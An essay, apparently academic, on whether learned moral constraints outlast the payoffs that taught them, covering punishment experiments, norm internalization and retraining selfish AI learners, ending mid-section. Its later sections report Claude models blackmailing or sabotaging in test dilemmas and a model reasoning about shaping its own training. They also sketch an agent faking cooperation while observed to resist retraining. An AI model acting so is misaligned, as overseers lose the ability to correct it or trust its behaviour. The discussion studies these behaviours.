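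The experiment doesn't prove that people will enforce every rule. Each contributor lost 0.8 units per contribution and the other three players gained 0.6 between them, so contributing still looked generous even though the group lost 0.2 overall. The punishers may have applied a rule that works well in ordinary life to a game where it does harm.

Punishment can also fall on the wrong people. In the same experiment, above-average contributors received 0.35 units of punishment per round, while below-average contributors received 1.20. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, studied *antisocial punishment*, in which players punish those who contribute the most. They enlarged the groups from the usual four players to twelve and had 118 people play six rounds with punishment and six without. Antisocial punishment raises *e*, the chance that a cooperator is penalized. If a group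 penalizes 70 per cent of defectors but also 50 per cent of cooperators, a 3-point penalty takes, on average, only 0.6 points more from a defector than from a cooperator, which is less than the 1 point gained by defecting. If the group penalizes cooperators more often than defectors, agents learn to defect, and a larger penalty makes them learn it faster.

### Does pressure presuppose morality?

Fehr and Gächter's players punished free-riders out of anger that did not depend on profit. McKee and colleagues built a concern for reputation into their learners, and Vinitsky and colleagues built in a desire to punish along with the group. These studies explain how agents with such motives can govern the behaviour of others, including maximizers. If we explained the motives by more pressure, we would still have to explain the motives of whoever applied it.

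Partner choice and payment are different, because enforcement can benefit the enforcer. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners avoided cheats for selfish reasons, and Yang and colleagues' learners paid for help that was worth more to them than the payment. Some pressure can therefore arise among selfish agents, but it protects people only when somebody gains by protecting them. Suppose an employer treats his customers fairly and abuses workers who cannot find other jobs. A selfish customer has no reason to take her business elsewhere, and a selfish competitor has no reason to pay him to stop. The workers need somebody who objects to the abuse even though it does not harm her.

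It might not take many such people. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a single player can spend 4 tokens to assign three punishment points, which is enough to make free-riding worse than contributing when everyone else contributes. Suppose three maximizers were sure that the fourth member of their group would do this to any of them who held back. Each would then do best to contribute as long as the others did, and she would never have to spend the tokens. But they would have to believe that she would spend them even in the last round, for no return, and they could not believe that of one another. They would also learn to follow whatever rule she was angry enough to enforce.

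## Can a constraint outlast the payoffs that taught it?

Suppose the only player who would pay to punish free-riders leaves the group. The three maximizers who contributed because of her will stop as soon as they know she has left. A payoff learner will take longer to stop, because it has to discover from its own payoffs that nobody punishes free-riding any more.

The delay can be long. Suppose a learner plays the standard game with partners who always cooperate, and loses 2 points each time it defects. It earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. When the penalties stop, defecting earns 3, but the learner still estimates its value at 1. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, it must defect seven times before the estimate passes 2. That takes about 140 rounds if it tries defecting in 5 per cent of them, and a learner that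 has stopped experimenting will cooperate for ever.

Such a learner keeps the rule only because it doesn't know that breaking it now pays, whereas a moral constraint has to hold even when the agent knows that breaking it would pay. *Internalization* is the change from following a rule for its payoff to following it even without the payoff. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* describes acting on an internalized norm as an end in itself, no longer a way to reach other goals or avoid sanctions.

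### From means to end

John Stuart Mill described such a change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). People first want money for what it buys, but some come to associate it so closely with enjoyment that they want the money itself, even if they never spend it. Mill thought that virtue could develop in the same way. A child behaves well to get pleasure or avoid pain, and later wants to behave well for its own sake. He added that people can keep doing something out of habit after the desire that led them to do it has faded.

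Mill also saw a weakness in this account, since the association may dissolve if a thoughtful person notices that her moral feelings are products of her upbringing. He thought it would survive if it had a natural basis, which he found in people's desire for unity with one another. A payoff learner has no such desire to support the association.

Guilt, which Gauthier expected upbringing to instil, might last longer. If childhood penalties have left Laura with enough guilt to outweigh the gain from cheating Claudia, she will keep her promise even if she knows nobody will punish her. Her guilt might fade if she cheated often enough without being caught, but she doesn't cheat, so she never has the experiences that could weaken it.

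A rule can also survive because the learner attaches value to an act rather than to its outcome. A simple Q-learner, for example, stores a value for each act without predicting what the act will lead to. If it finds out that the penalties for defecting have ended, its stored value for defecting stays low until it receives new payoffs. A learner that predicts each act's outcome and values that outcome will defect as soon as it finds out.

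*How we learn social norms* proposes that people might internalize a norm by building it into their moral values, treating it as what the majority does, or storing it as a default for uncertain situations. Only the first is clearly a constraint. Someone who follows the majority will change when the majority does, and someone using a default may drop it once she works out what would benefit her more.

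### How a norm could form and fade

*Modelling social norms* describes a model by the theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets in which people come to approve of what they do. Let *x* be how much someone contributes to a common project, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and let *y* be how much she thinks she ought to contribute. She feels discomfort when the two differ. After she acts, her norm moves part of the way towards her conduct:

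new *y* = *y* + *a*(*x* − *y*).

The model also includes the influence of peers and authorities, but this part alone shows how pressure could leave Laura with a norm. If *a* is 0.1 and penalties make her contribute everything, her norm rises from 0 to 0.88 in 20 rounds.

The penalties then end. If contributing everything loses her 1 point and her discomfort takes away 2.5(*y* − *x*)² points, she does best by contributing 0.2 less than her norm. Her norm has outlasted the penalties, but it drops by 0.02 each time she falls short, and after about 34 more rounds she contributes nothing.

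Other people can stop this decline. If Laura's norm also moves a tenth of the way towards what her groupmates do, and they keep contributing everything, her norm settles at 0.8 and she contributes 0.6. If their penalties end when hers do and they slip as she does, her norm falls twice as fast. On these assumptions, a newcomer's constraint can last in a group that still follows the rule, but a whole group trained by the same penalties will gradually lose it once the penalties end.

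A group might therefore invest in teaching as well as punishment. *The whip and the Bible* (2021) treats internalization as an investment that turns some members into "acolytes", who cooperate voluntarily, and leaves the rest as "opportunists". Suppose punishment takes 1 point per round and teaching takes 10 points once. Teaching is the better investment if its effect lasts more than ten rounds.

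### Taking the incentive away

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether people who learn to cooperate because it is profitable still cooperate when it isn't. They randomly assigned 96 people to one of two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the cooperative version, cheating a cooperator paid 5, mutual cooperation 4, mutual defection 1 and being cheated 0, and the chance of another round with the same partner was seven in eight. In the uncooperative version, cheating paid 6 and the chance of another round was only one in eight. Cooperation can be profitable, by the grim trigger formula, if the chance of another round is at least one quarter in the first version and two fifths in the second. As expected, most people learned to cooperate in the first and defect in the second.

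After about 50 rounds, everyone played several anonymous games once each. In one, the dictator game, a player receives 100 units and decides how many to give to someone who can do nothing in return. A payoff maximizer would give nothing. People from the cooperative version gave 22.7 per cent on average, compared with 9.5 per cent for those from the uncooperative version. The two groups had similar total earnings by then, because Peysakhovich and Rand had given them different starting amounts.

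The players might have been rewarding or punishing people like their earlier partners, since the recipients had taken part in the same session. To check, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 Americans and told them that the recipients had not played the earlier game. Those who had played the cooperative version gave 27.4 per cent, and the others gave 16.5 per cent. In another experiment, people who had played the cooperative version also paid more to punish selfishness towards third parties, so the game had affected how they judged other people's conduct too.

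Everyone in the first experiment answered three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and the effect depended on how they did. Among the 65 people who got at least one wrong, the cooperative version led to more generosity. Among the 31 who got all three right, Peysakhovich and Rand found no significant difference. That group was small, so the experiment might have missed a weaker effect, but the result fits Mill's worry that reflection can undo a learned association.

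Peysakhovich and Rand had no comparison group that skipped the repeated games, so they couldn't tell whether the cooperative version had made people more generous or the uncooperative one had made them less so. *From good institutions to good norms* reports a related experiment, in which people who had played a repeated public goods game with punishment by a central institution later gave more in a dictator game than people who had played without the institution. The institution did not directly make them more willing to punish others.

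None of this shows that the change lasts. The players made their one-shot choices within minutes of the repeated games and didn't see the results of one choice before making the next, so they had little chance to adjust. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two earlier studies in which researchers changed a repeated game so that cooperation no longer paid. Some cooperation carried over at first, but it soon fell to a very low level.

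Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed people for longer after an incentive ended. They recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table averages the weekly number of late arrivals at each centre.

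| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine made lateness more common, and removing it did not bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents were selfish throughout but learned something from the fine. A parent might value the extra time at 20 shekels, and at first see a one in ten chance that the centre will respond to lateness with something as bad as losing 300 shekels, such as expelling the child. The expected loss is 30 shekels, so he comes on time. When the centre introduces the fine, he concludes that 10 shekels is the worst that can happen, and he starts coming late. Once the centre drops the fine, coming late costs him nothing, so he keeps doing it.

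The other explanation is that parents had thought of the teachers as generous people whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the extra care into a service with a price, and parents bought as much as they wanted. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why parents went on doing so once the price was zero. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

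The two studies suggest different answers partly because they tested different things. People learned to cooperate in Peysakhovich and Rand's repeated games, and that new habit could then carry over. Parents never learned to be punctual from the fine, so they had no new habit to keep once it was removed. If the second explanation is right, the fine weakened a restraint they already had.

People also learned different things from the incentives. In the cooperative games, they learned that others returned their cooperation, while the parents learned how little their centre would charge for lateness. A larger fine would probably have made the parents punctual, as Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge, but the parents might still have seen it as a price.

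### Selection for moral preferences

Everyone in these experiments already had some mixture of selfish and social motives. Selection might explain such a mixture whether people inherit their preferences or learn them from the previous generation.

Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, studied which preferences would survive. They found that selection favours an agent they call *Homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as she does. If π(*x*, *y*) is her own payoff when she does *x* and her partner does *y*, she values the outcome at

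(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is her actual payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as her. The weight *k* runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one who considers only the second part.

In the standard game, if Claudia cooperates, Laura values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 3 − 2*k*. If Claudia defects, Laura values cooperating at 2*k* and defecting at 1. In both cases, Laura values cooperating 2*k* − 1 more than defecting, so she prefers to cooperate if *k* is more than one half. This difference replaces the slope of −1 that draws a payoff learner towards defection.

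As in MacIntosh's proposal, Laura maximizes but has new preferences. However, MacIntosh's agent cooperates only with people like herself, while a *Homo moralis* with *k* above one half cooperates in this game even with someone she knows will cheat her. Such a *Homo moralis* could survive competition with selfish agents only if she met enough others of her kind.

Alger and Weibull's result depends on *assortative matching*, meaning that people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. This can happen when people learn their values from their neighbours and also deal mostly with their neighbours. Suppose a rare cooperator among defectors meets another cooperator with probability *s*. Her average payoff is 2*s*, while the defectors, who nearly always meet each other, average 1. Cooperators can therefore spread if *s* is more than one half.

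More generally, Alger and Weibull show that the *Homo moralis* whose *k* equals *s* can resist invasion by other types. A population that behaves differently from this type is open to invasion. Evolution favors purely selfish preferences only if *s* is zero, the population is large and people can't observe one another's preferences.

A small amount of assortment may not change behaviour. If *s* is 0.25, selection favours a *k* of 0.25, and an agent with that *k* defects in the standard game, just as a selfish one does. She would cooperate if her partner gained enough relative to what she gave up. For example, she would give up 1 point to bring her partner 5, as would any agent with a *k* above one fifth.

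Moderate morality can even hinder cooperation. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, studied repeated games in which players rely on grim trigger, the threat to defect forever after one defection. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for cheating a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. An agent with a *k* of 0.4 is still tempted to cheat a cooperator, since she values cheating at 6.8 and cooperating at 6. But she would not carry out the threat, because against a defector she values cooperating at 2.4 and defecting at 2. Two selfish players can use the threat to sustain cooperation if another round is likely enough, but two players with a *k* of 0.4 can't.

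Alger and Weibull's model also assumes that the population faces the same kind of interaction for many generations. It explains why people might be born or raised with a moral preference, but not how a selfish adult could acquire one.

### Is one-shot cooperation left over from repeated games?

According to one influential theory, people cooperate with strangers because their ancestors rarely met any. In small groups, almost everyone you dealt with was someone you would meet again. You lost more by cheating such a person than by being needlessly nice to someone you would never see again. Selection therefore favoured people who treated every encounter within the group as the start of a relationship. On this theory, cooperation in one-shot games is a constraint that has lasted many generations beyond the payoffs that produced it.

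Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) challenge the first step of this theory in *Super-additive cooperation*. They simulated the evolution of players who interacted in pairs. In each interaction, both players had one unit and could transfer any part of it to the other, and the amount transferred doubled in value. A strategy consisted of a first transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's previous transfer.

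Cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues restricted which rules could evolve. Without restrictions, the first players to spread were *escalators*, who gave more than they had just received. *Ambiguous reciprocators* then replaced them. These players gave more than they received from stingy partners and less than they received from generous ones. Finally, players who always gave less than they received took over, and cooperation collapsed. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

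A simple example shows why escalators are vulnerable. Suppose they respond to a transfer of *p* by transferring 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Two of them transfer everything and earn 2 each per interaction. A newcomer who holds back one unit saves 1 but receives 0.8 less, which would have been worth 1.6 to her, so she loses. If escalators instead respond by transferring 0.8 + 0.2*p*, holding back one unit reduces what she receives by only 0.2, worth 0.4, so she gains.

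But as long as everyone transfers everything, both kinds of escalator earn the same. Selection therefore favors neither, and the second kind can gradually replace the first by chance, just as unconditional cooperators spread among Danielson's agents.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. In its simulations, players who remembered only the last round came to cooperate fully in every prisoner's dilemma where that gave the highest joint payoff. This required frequent mutation and populations of about 1,000; in populations of 100, cooperation often failed. Nowak explains that mutation keeps a large population varied, which slows its drift towards unconditional cooperation.

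Nowak's players could only cooperate or defect, so they could not undermine cooperation by giving slightly less. The mutations in his model also favoured strategies that respond almost predictably, and without this bias the process worked much less well. His result shows that repetition can be enough for cooperation when there are two options and the population is large and varied. Efferson and colleagues' challenge still applies to help that comes in degrees, such as sharing food or looking after someone's children.

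Efferson and colleagues also tested competition between groups, in which groups with more resources tended to win. Group competition alone supported cooperation only when migration was low, contests depended heavily on differences in resources, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. When the researchers combined group competition with repeated interaction, cooperation lasted under a much wider range of conditions, because competition favoured groups in which cooperation hadn't yet collapsed.

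The combined model predicts generosity within the group and stinginess outside it. Efferson and colleagues found this pattern when people from two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played the game once. They made larger first transfers to members of their own group and tended to return more than they received. With members of the other group, they started low and returned less. Several evolutionary histories could have produced this behaviour, but if Efferson and colleagues are right about its origin, the inherited constraint is weakest towards outsiders because cooperating with them rarely benefited our ancestors.

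### Inheriting the capacity to internalize

Selection might also favour a general capacity to adopt whatever norms a group teaches. In 2003 Herbert Gintis proposed that this capacity spread because many norms, such as those about hygiene or hard work, benefit the people who adopt them. Norms that require sacrifice could then spread along with the useful ones. For example, someone who gains 3 points from the useful norms and loses 2 from the altruistic ones is still 1 point ahead. The argument assumes that people can't easily internalize only the norms that benefit them, since anyone who could would be 3 points ahead.

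Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson modelled the evolution of this capacity in 2017. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) replicated and extended their work. Agents lived in groups of 16 and could cooperate and punish defectors in each of 40 rounds. Each agent inherited one weight for following the group's moral rules and another for doing what most others did. Both weights began between 0 and 0.05, so the first agents' choices depended almost entirely on their own payoffs. Groups that cooperated more were more likely to reproduce, and so were agents with higher payoffs.

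After 30,000 generations, the weight on moral rules had risen to between 0.2 and 0.4 in populations whose rules strongly encouraged punishment, and more than 80 per cent of their agents cooperated. Only 3 per cent cooperated when the rules put full value on cooperating and half that on punishing. A likely reason is that an agent who internalizes a rule to cooperate loses points to selfish neighbours, while one who internalizes a rule to punish gives those neighbours a reason to cooperate.

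When the weight on doing what others did started close to zero, it stayed there. Kido and Takezawa then gave agents a higher starting weight, averaging 0.3, assuming that conformity had already evolved for other purposes, such as learning useful skills. In this version, conformity could also sustain cooperation.

These populations began as near-maximizers and became norm-followers, but no single agent made that change. The agents revised their behaviour many times during their lives, always using the weights they had inherited. An agent born with both weights at zero would cooperate only as long as other agents' behaviour made cooperation the choice with the higher payoff.

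Gavrilets's other model, in which Laura's norm moves towards her conduct, does describe change within a person's lifetime. But her norm affects her behaviour only because she already feels discomfort when she falls short of it. Without that discomfort, 20 rounds of penalties would still raise her norm to 0.88, but she would contribute nothing in the round after they ended.

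## Can an agent trained to be selfish be retrained?

Penalties can't make a pure payoff learner care about anything new, because it still learns only from its own payoffs after the penalties end. But people who build artificial learners can change what the learner counts as a reward without changing the game, which parents, neighbours and rulers can't do. Whether this can reform a selfish agent depends on what the agent learns from the new reward and how hard its old policy is to change.

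### Turning moral theories into rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote intrinsic moral rewards for Q-learners, based on three traditions in moral philosophy. They later used similar rewards in the mixed populations where selfish learners mostly defected. The rewards are:

- *utilitarian*: the learner's own payoff plus its partner's;
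- *norm-based*: −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise;
- *equality*, a virtue: 1 − |own payoff − partner's payoff| / (own payoff + partner's payoff);
- *kindness*, another virtue: 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting;
- *mixed virtue*: *β* × the equality reward + (1 − *β*) × the kindness reward, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1.

The table works these out for the standard game. In the norm-based row, "cooperator" and "defector" refer to the partner's previous move.

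| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Utilitarian** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Norm-based** | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Mixed (*β* = 0.5)** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If *x* and *y* are again the two players' probabilities of cooperating, the utilitarian learner's expected reward is 2 + *x* + *y*. Its slope in *x* is now +1 instead of −1, so the learner moves towards cooperating with everyone, including partners who defect. The equality learner's expected reward is *y* if it cooperates and 1 − *y* if it defects, so it gets more reward from cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time.

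All these learners still maximize, but no longer only their own payoff. By Gauthier's definition they have no internal constraint, because the reward changes how much each option is worth before the learner chooses, as guilt did for Laura. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the new reward doesn't depend on somebody noticing the offence, so a learner gains nothing from knowing that nobody is watching.

Tennant and colleagues paired each type with every other type and with a selfish learner for 10,000 rounds, and ran each pairing 100 times. Each payoff in their game was 1 point higher than in the standard one. By the end, the utilitarian, norm-based, kind and mixed learners always cooperated with one another, and the selfish learner always cheated them. The equality learner protected itself by defecting against the selfish one. But it ended in mutual defection with another equality learner in half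 the runs, and it cheated the other moral learners in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate fully with other moral learners.

Combining the virtues didn't protect the mixed learner, apparently because its reward favoured cooperating even with a defector. In the study's game, an unequal outcome earns 0.4 for equality. With equal weights, cooperating with a defector is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, while defecting is worth 0.5. Within a single round, defecting becomes the better reply only if equality has more than 62.5 per cent of the weight.

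### Too much virtue

A reward can also make agents so self-sacrificing that they harm the group. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) simulates 100 agents that cross bridges between islands to find food. Agents can starve, and those that fall into the water drown unless another agent rescues them. Each agent has a score from −1 to 1 for each of courage, generosity and honesty, and it adjusts these scores according to the rewards its actions bring.

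The water's current also has a strength *s* between −1 and 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than *s*. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2. Success means one more agent survives, while failure means the rescuer drowns too. When nobody else would help, an attempt changes the number of survivors by −*s* on average. Attempts therefore save lives on average only when *s* is below zero, so the best score for courage is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. This fits Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes.

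Stenseke compared several rewards by the death rates they produced, where a rate of 1 means five deaths a day. The rate was 3.04 when agents learned from a selfish reward and 2.45 when they only inherited their scores and didn't learn. Rewarding agents for praise and penalizing them for blame lowered it only to 2.22, partly because praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving. A hybrid of selfish and selfless rewards produced the lowest rate, 1.84.

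Some agents could also copy the scores of others that had the same aims and had earned more reward. This raised the death rate among selfish agents to 4.08, because they copied agents that were better at being selfish and so became worse for one another. Stenseke fixed each agent's type of reward from the start, so no selfish agent had to change its aims.

### Judging another's payoff by one's own

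A utilitarian reward depends on the partner's payoff, which designers can see in a simulation but often can't elsewhere. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built agents that estimate that payoff. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same prediction to what happens to another agent, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The researchers use these estimates to give the agent a concern for others, either by adding a term to its reward or by changing how strongly it updates its policy.

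Five agents played Escape Room, where three must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each. Ordinary payoff learners never learned to pull it. Some of the new agents reached the best possible total of 17. In a simplified calculation, an agent whose pull opens the door loses 1 point and raises the average payoff of the other four by 20/4 = 5. It therefore has a reason to pull if it gives their average payoff more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own.

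In Clean Up, agents that disliked unequal outcomes each did about a fifth of the cleaning and took about a fifth of the apples. They collected about 12 per cent fewer apples than the most productive group, benevolent agents that could read one another's true rewards. But in that group the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. In a third game, Commons Harvest, benevolent agents that estimated one another's rewards learned to leave apples on the trees so that more would grow. Their total was double the payoff learners', though agents that could read true rewards did better.

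Mohamed and colleagues distinguish estimating how someone else is doing from caring about it. Their agents learned to make this estimate from their own rewards, so a payoff maximizer could also learn to do it and use it to exploit others. The researchers added the concern for others themselves, after a short warm-up in which the agents learned to estimate rewards, but they didn't first train the agents to be selfish and then try to retrain them.

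### Retraining a selfish language model

A simple Q-learner doesn't resist a new reward, but it can be slow to adjust to one, just as it can be slow to adjust when penalties end. If its designers replace its own payoffs with the utilitarian reward, it has to try cooperating to learn that cooperation now earns more, so a selfish learner that has stopped experimenting will never learn this.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried this kind of switch with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Before each move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs and both players' previous moves, without mentioning cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. The model had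 to answer "action1" or "action2", without explanation, and lost 6 points for any other answer.

In the main experiments, the model's partner was either tit-for-tat or another copy of the model that was also learning. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, with five rounds per episode against tit-for-tat or three against another model. The researchers averaged the results over five runs. They first trained separate models on four rewards:

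| Reward | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | To defect almost every time |
| Norm-based (−3 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated) | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to prefer cooperation in general |
| Total payoff | To cooperate |
| Own payoff plus the norm-based penalty | To avoid defecting against a cooperator, while cooperating about half the time overall |

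Results were similar when two models learned together, although those trained on the total payoff or the combined reward defected slightly more.

The combined reward is the closest to Gauthier's conditional cooperation. In this game, defecting always earns the model 1 more point that round than cooperating. The 3-point penalty outweighs this gain, but applies only if the partner cooperated in the previous round. The best policy for maximizing each round's reward separately is therefore to copy the partner's last move.

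The selfish model did poorly even at maximizing its own payoff. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting soon earns only 1 point a round, while always cooperating earns 3. The model probably missed this because it learned from the immediate reward for each answer, not from how that answer affected its partner's next move. The strategy it later had to unlearn was therefore short-sighted as well as selfish, and a maximizer that considered future rewards would already have had a reason to abandon it.

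Tennant and colleagues trained models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. One group switched to the norm-based reward and another to the total payoff. Both groups partly unlearned the selfish strategy, whether they played against tit-for-tat or another learning model. By the end of training, they still cooperated less than models that had received only moral rewards. The researchers attribute this to the shorter moral training.

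In later tests, the retrained models played much like models that were never trained to be selfish, though they fell further short of the utilitarian and norm-based standards. The experiment shows that a new reward can largely replace a selfish policy in a model that has no information that it is being retrained.

The norm-based reward has a particular difficulty with a model that already defects, because against tit-for-tat such a model usually faces a partner that has just defected, and the norm doesn't cover that case. Each episode began with a randomly chosen previous round. If its four possible outcomes were equally likely, a model that always defected would have been penalised in only about one round in five. The utilitarian reward would have favoured cooperation in every round.

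This may help explain a difference that appeared when the researchers described a game and the partner's last move without giving payoffs. Models retrained on the total payoff returned cooperation more often than chance, while those retrained on the norm returned defection more often than chance. Models trained only on the norm tended to return cooperation, so some effects of the selfish training may have lingered.

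### Did the model learn a principle?

To see whether the moral strategies carried over to other games, Tennant and colleagues tested the models in Chicken and three others, with new labels for the moves and a partner that chose at random. In Stag Hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other does. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, both players get 4 if they both defect, 1 if they both cooperate and nothing if they make different moves.

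A learner that maximized the total payoff would not cooperate in all of these. The table gives each move's average total payoff if the partner cooperates half the time.

| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

The models trained on the total payoff had learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation raises the total, and they cooperated almost every time in every game. This was at least as good as defecting in the first four games, but in Defective Coordination it produced only a quarter of the total that defecting would have.

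The norm carried over better. Models trained on it almost never defected in any game against a partner who had just cooperated. But a model can follow this norm without using information about the payoffs, and following it in Defective Coordination leaves both players worse off.

Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned which label to choose. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model appeared moral and the moral models appeared less moral, because each tended to choose the label that training had rewarded. Reversing both the rows and columns of the payoff table also made the selfish model appear more cooperative than the moral ones. When the prompt described cleaning a home with a flatmate, or named the prisoner's dilemma without listing payoffs, the models' choices became more random but still leaned in the directions they had learned.

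The training prompt was also an odd way to teach morality. Its question was which action would bring the model the highest possible score, and under the moral rewards the model learned to answer by cooperating. This is evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it adopted a moral principle.

### How far does moral training carry?

Experiments on larger language models provide more evidence about generalization, but these models did not begin as pure payoff maximizers. They had already learned from large amounts of human writing, and most had received some training in how to behave. Gemma had also learned from human text before Tennant and colleagues trained it to be selfish.

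Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but this reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent.

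Another set of examples, in which the assistant advised users about *their* ethical dilemmas, matched this improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the text and produced better results on a broader test of misbehaviour. Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct was higher, at 19 per cent.

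These findings suggest that a model generalizes further when it learns reasons along with acts. Tennant and colleagues rewarded Gemma only for which label it chose. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

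A model's earlier training can also change the effect of moral training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended conduct they had been trained on beforehand. The same retraining might therefore affect a formerly selfish agent differently from one with another history.

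Later work at Anthropic gives less reason for optimism. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning why it behaves well.

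### Would a maximizer welcome retraining?

Gemma could answer only with a short label, and its prompt didn't mention that its designers would change its reward. Suppose that Laura is a payoff maximizer who knows that someone plans to make her care about other people's payoffs. She doesn't yet care about those payoffs, so she judges the change only by her present aim of maximizing her own.

Retraining could still appeal to her. Suppose that everybody would cooperate with her after the change, and she would earn 2 by cooperating in return. If she stays selfish, a share *h* of her partners will find out and defect, leaving her with 1, while the rest will cooperate and she will earn 3 by cheating them. Her average payoff from staying selfish is

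*h* + 3(1 − *h*) = 3 − 2*h*.

She welcomes retraining only if *h* is more than one half. Gauthier's maximizer makes a similar calculation when she chooses a disposition, and so does MacIntosh's when she revises her preferences.

Even then, Laura would want to limit what the retraining changed. She could accept learning to care about people who reward her for it, but she would have no reason to accept learning to care about people who can never help her, or to keep promises that nobody checks. She would therefore resist learning some of the principles that she couldn't have learned from her own payoffs.

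If she can't refuse, she may have a reason to pretend she has changed. Suppose her trainers will observe her for 10 rounds with cooperative partners and leave her alone if she cooperates throughout. She gives up 1 point per round, or 10 in all. If her aims survive, she can then gain an extra point by cheating in each of the next 100 rounds. During the 10 observed rounds, her trainers would see the same behaviour whether she had changed or not. The plan could fail, because rewarding her for cooperating might make it a habit even if she began by pretending.

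*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its later training, apparently to protect goals it thinks its developers want. This kind of foresight can protect good aims as well as bad ones. If retraining made Laura care about Claudia, she would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to make her selfish again, even if becoming selfish would raise her payoff.

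## Would a constraint learned because it paid count as moral?

Suppose Laura is sincere. She keeps her promises even when she could safely break them, and she acquired this disposition because for years keeping promises benefited her more than breaking them did. Some philosophers would say this isn't enough to make her moral, because self-interest is the wrong kind of reason for keeping a promise.

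### The wrong kind of reason

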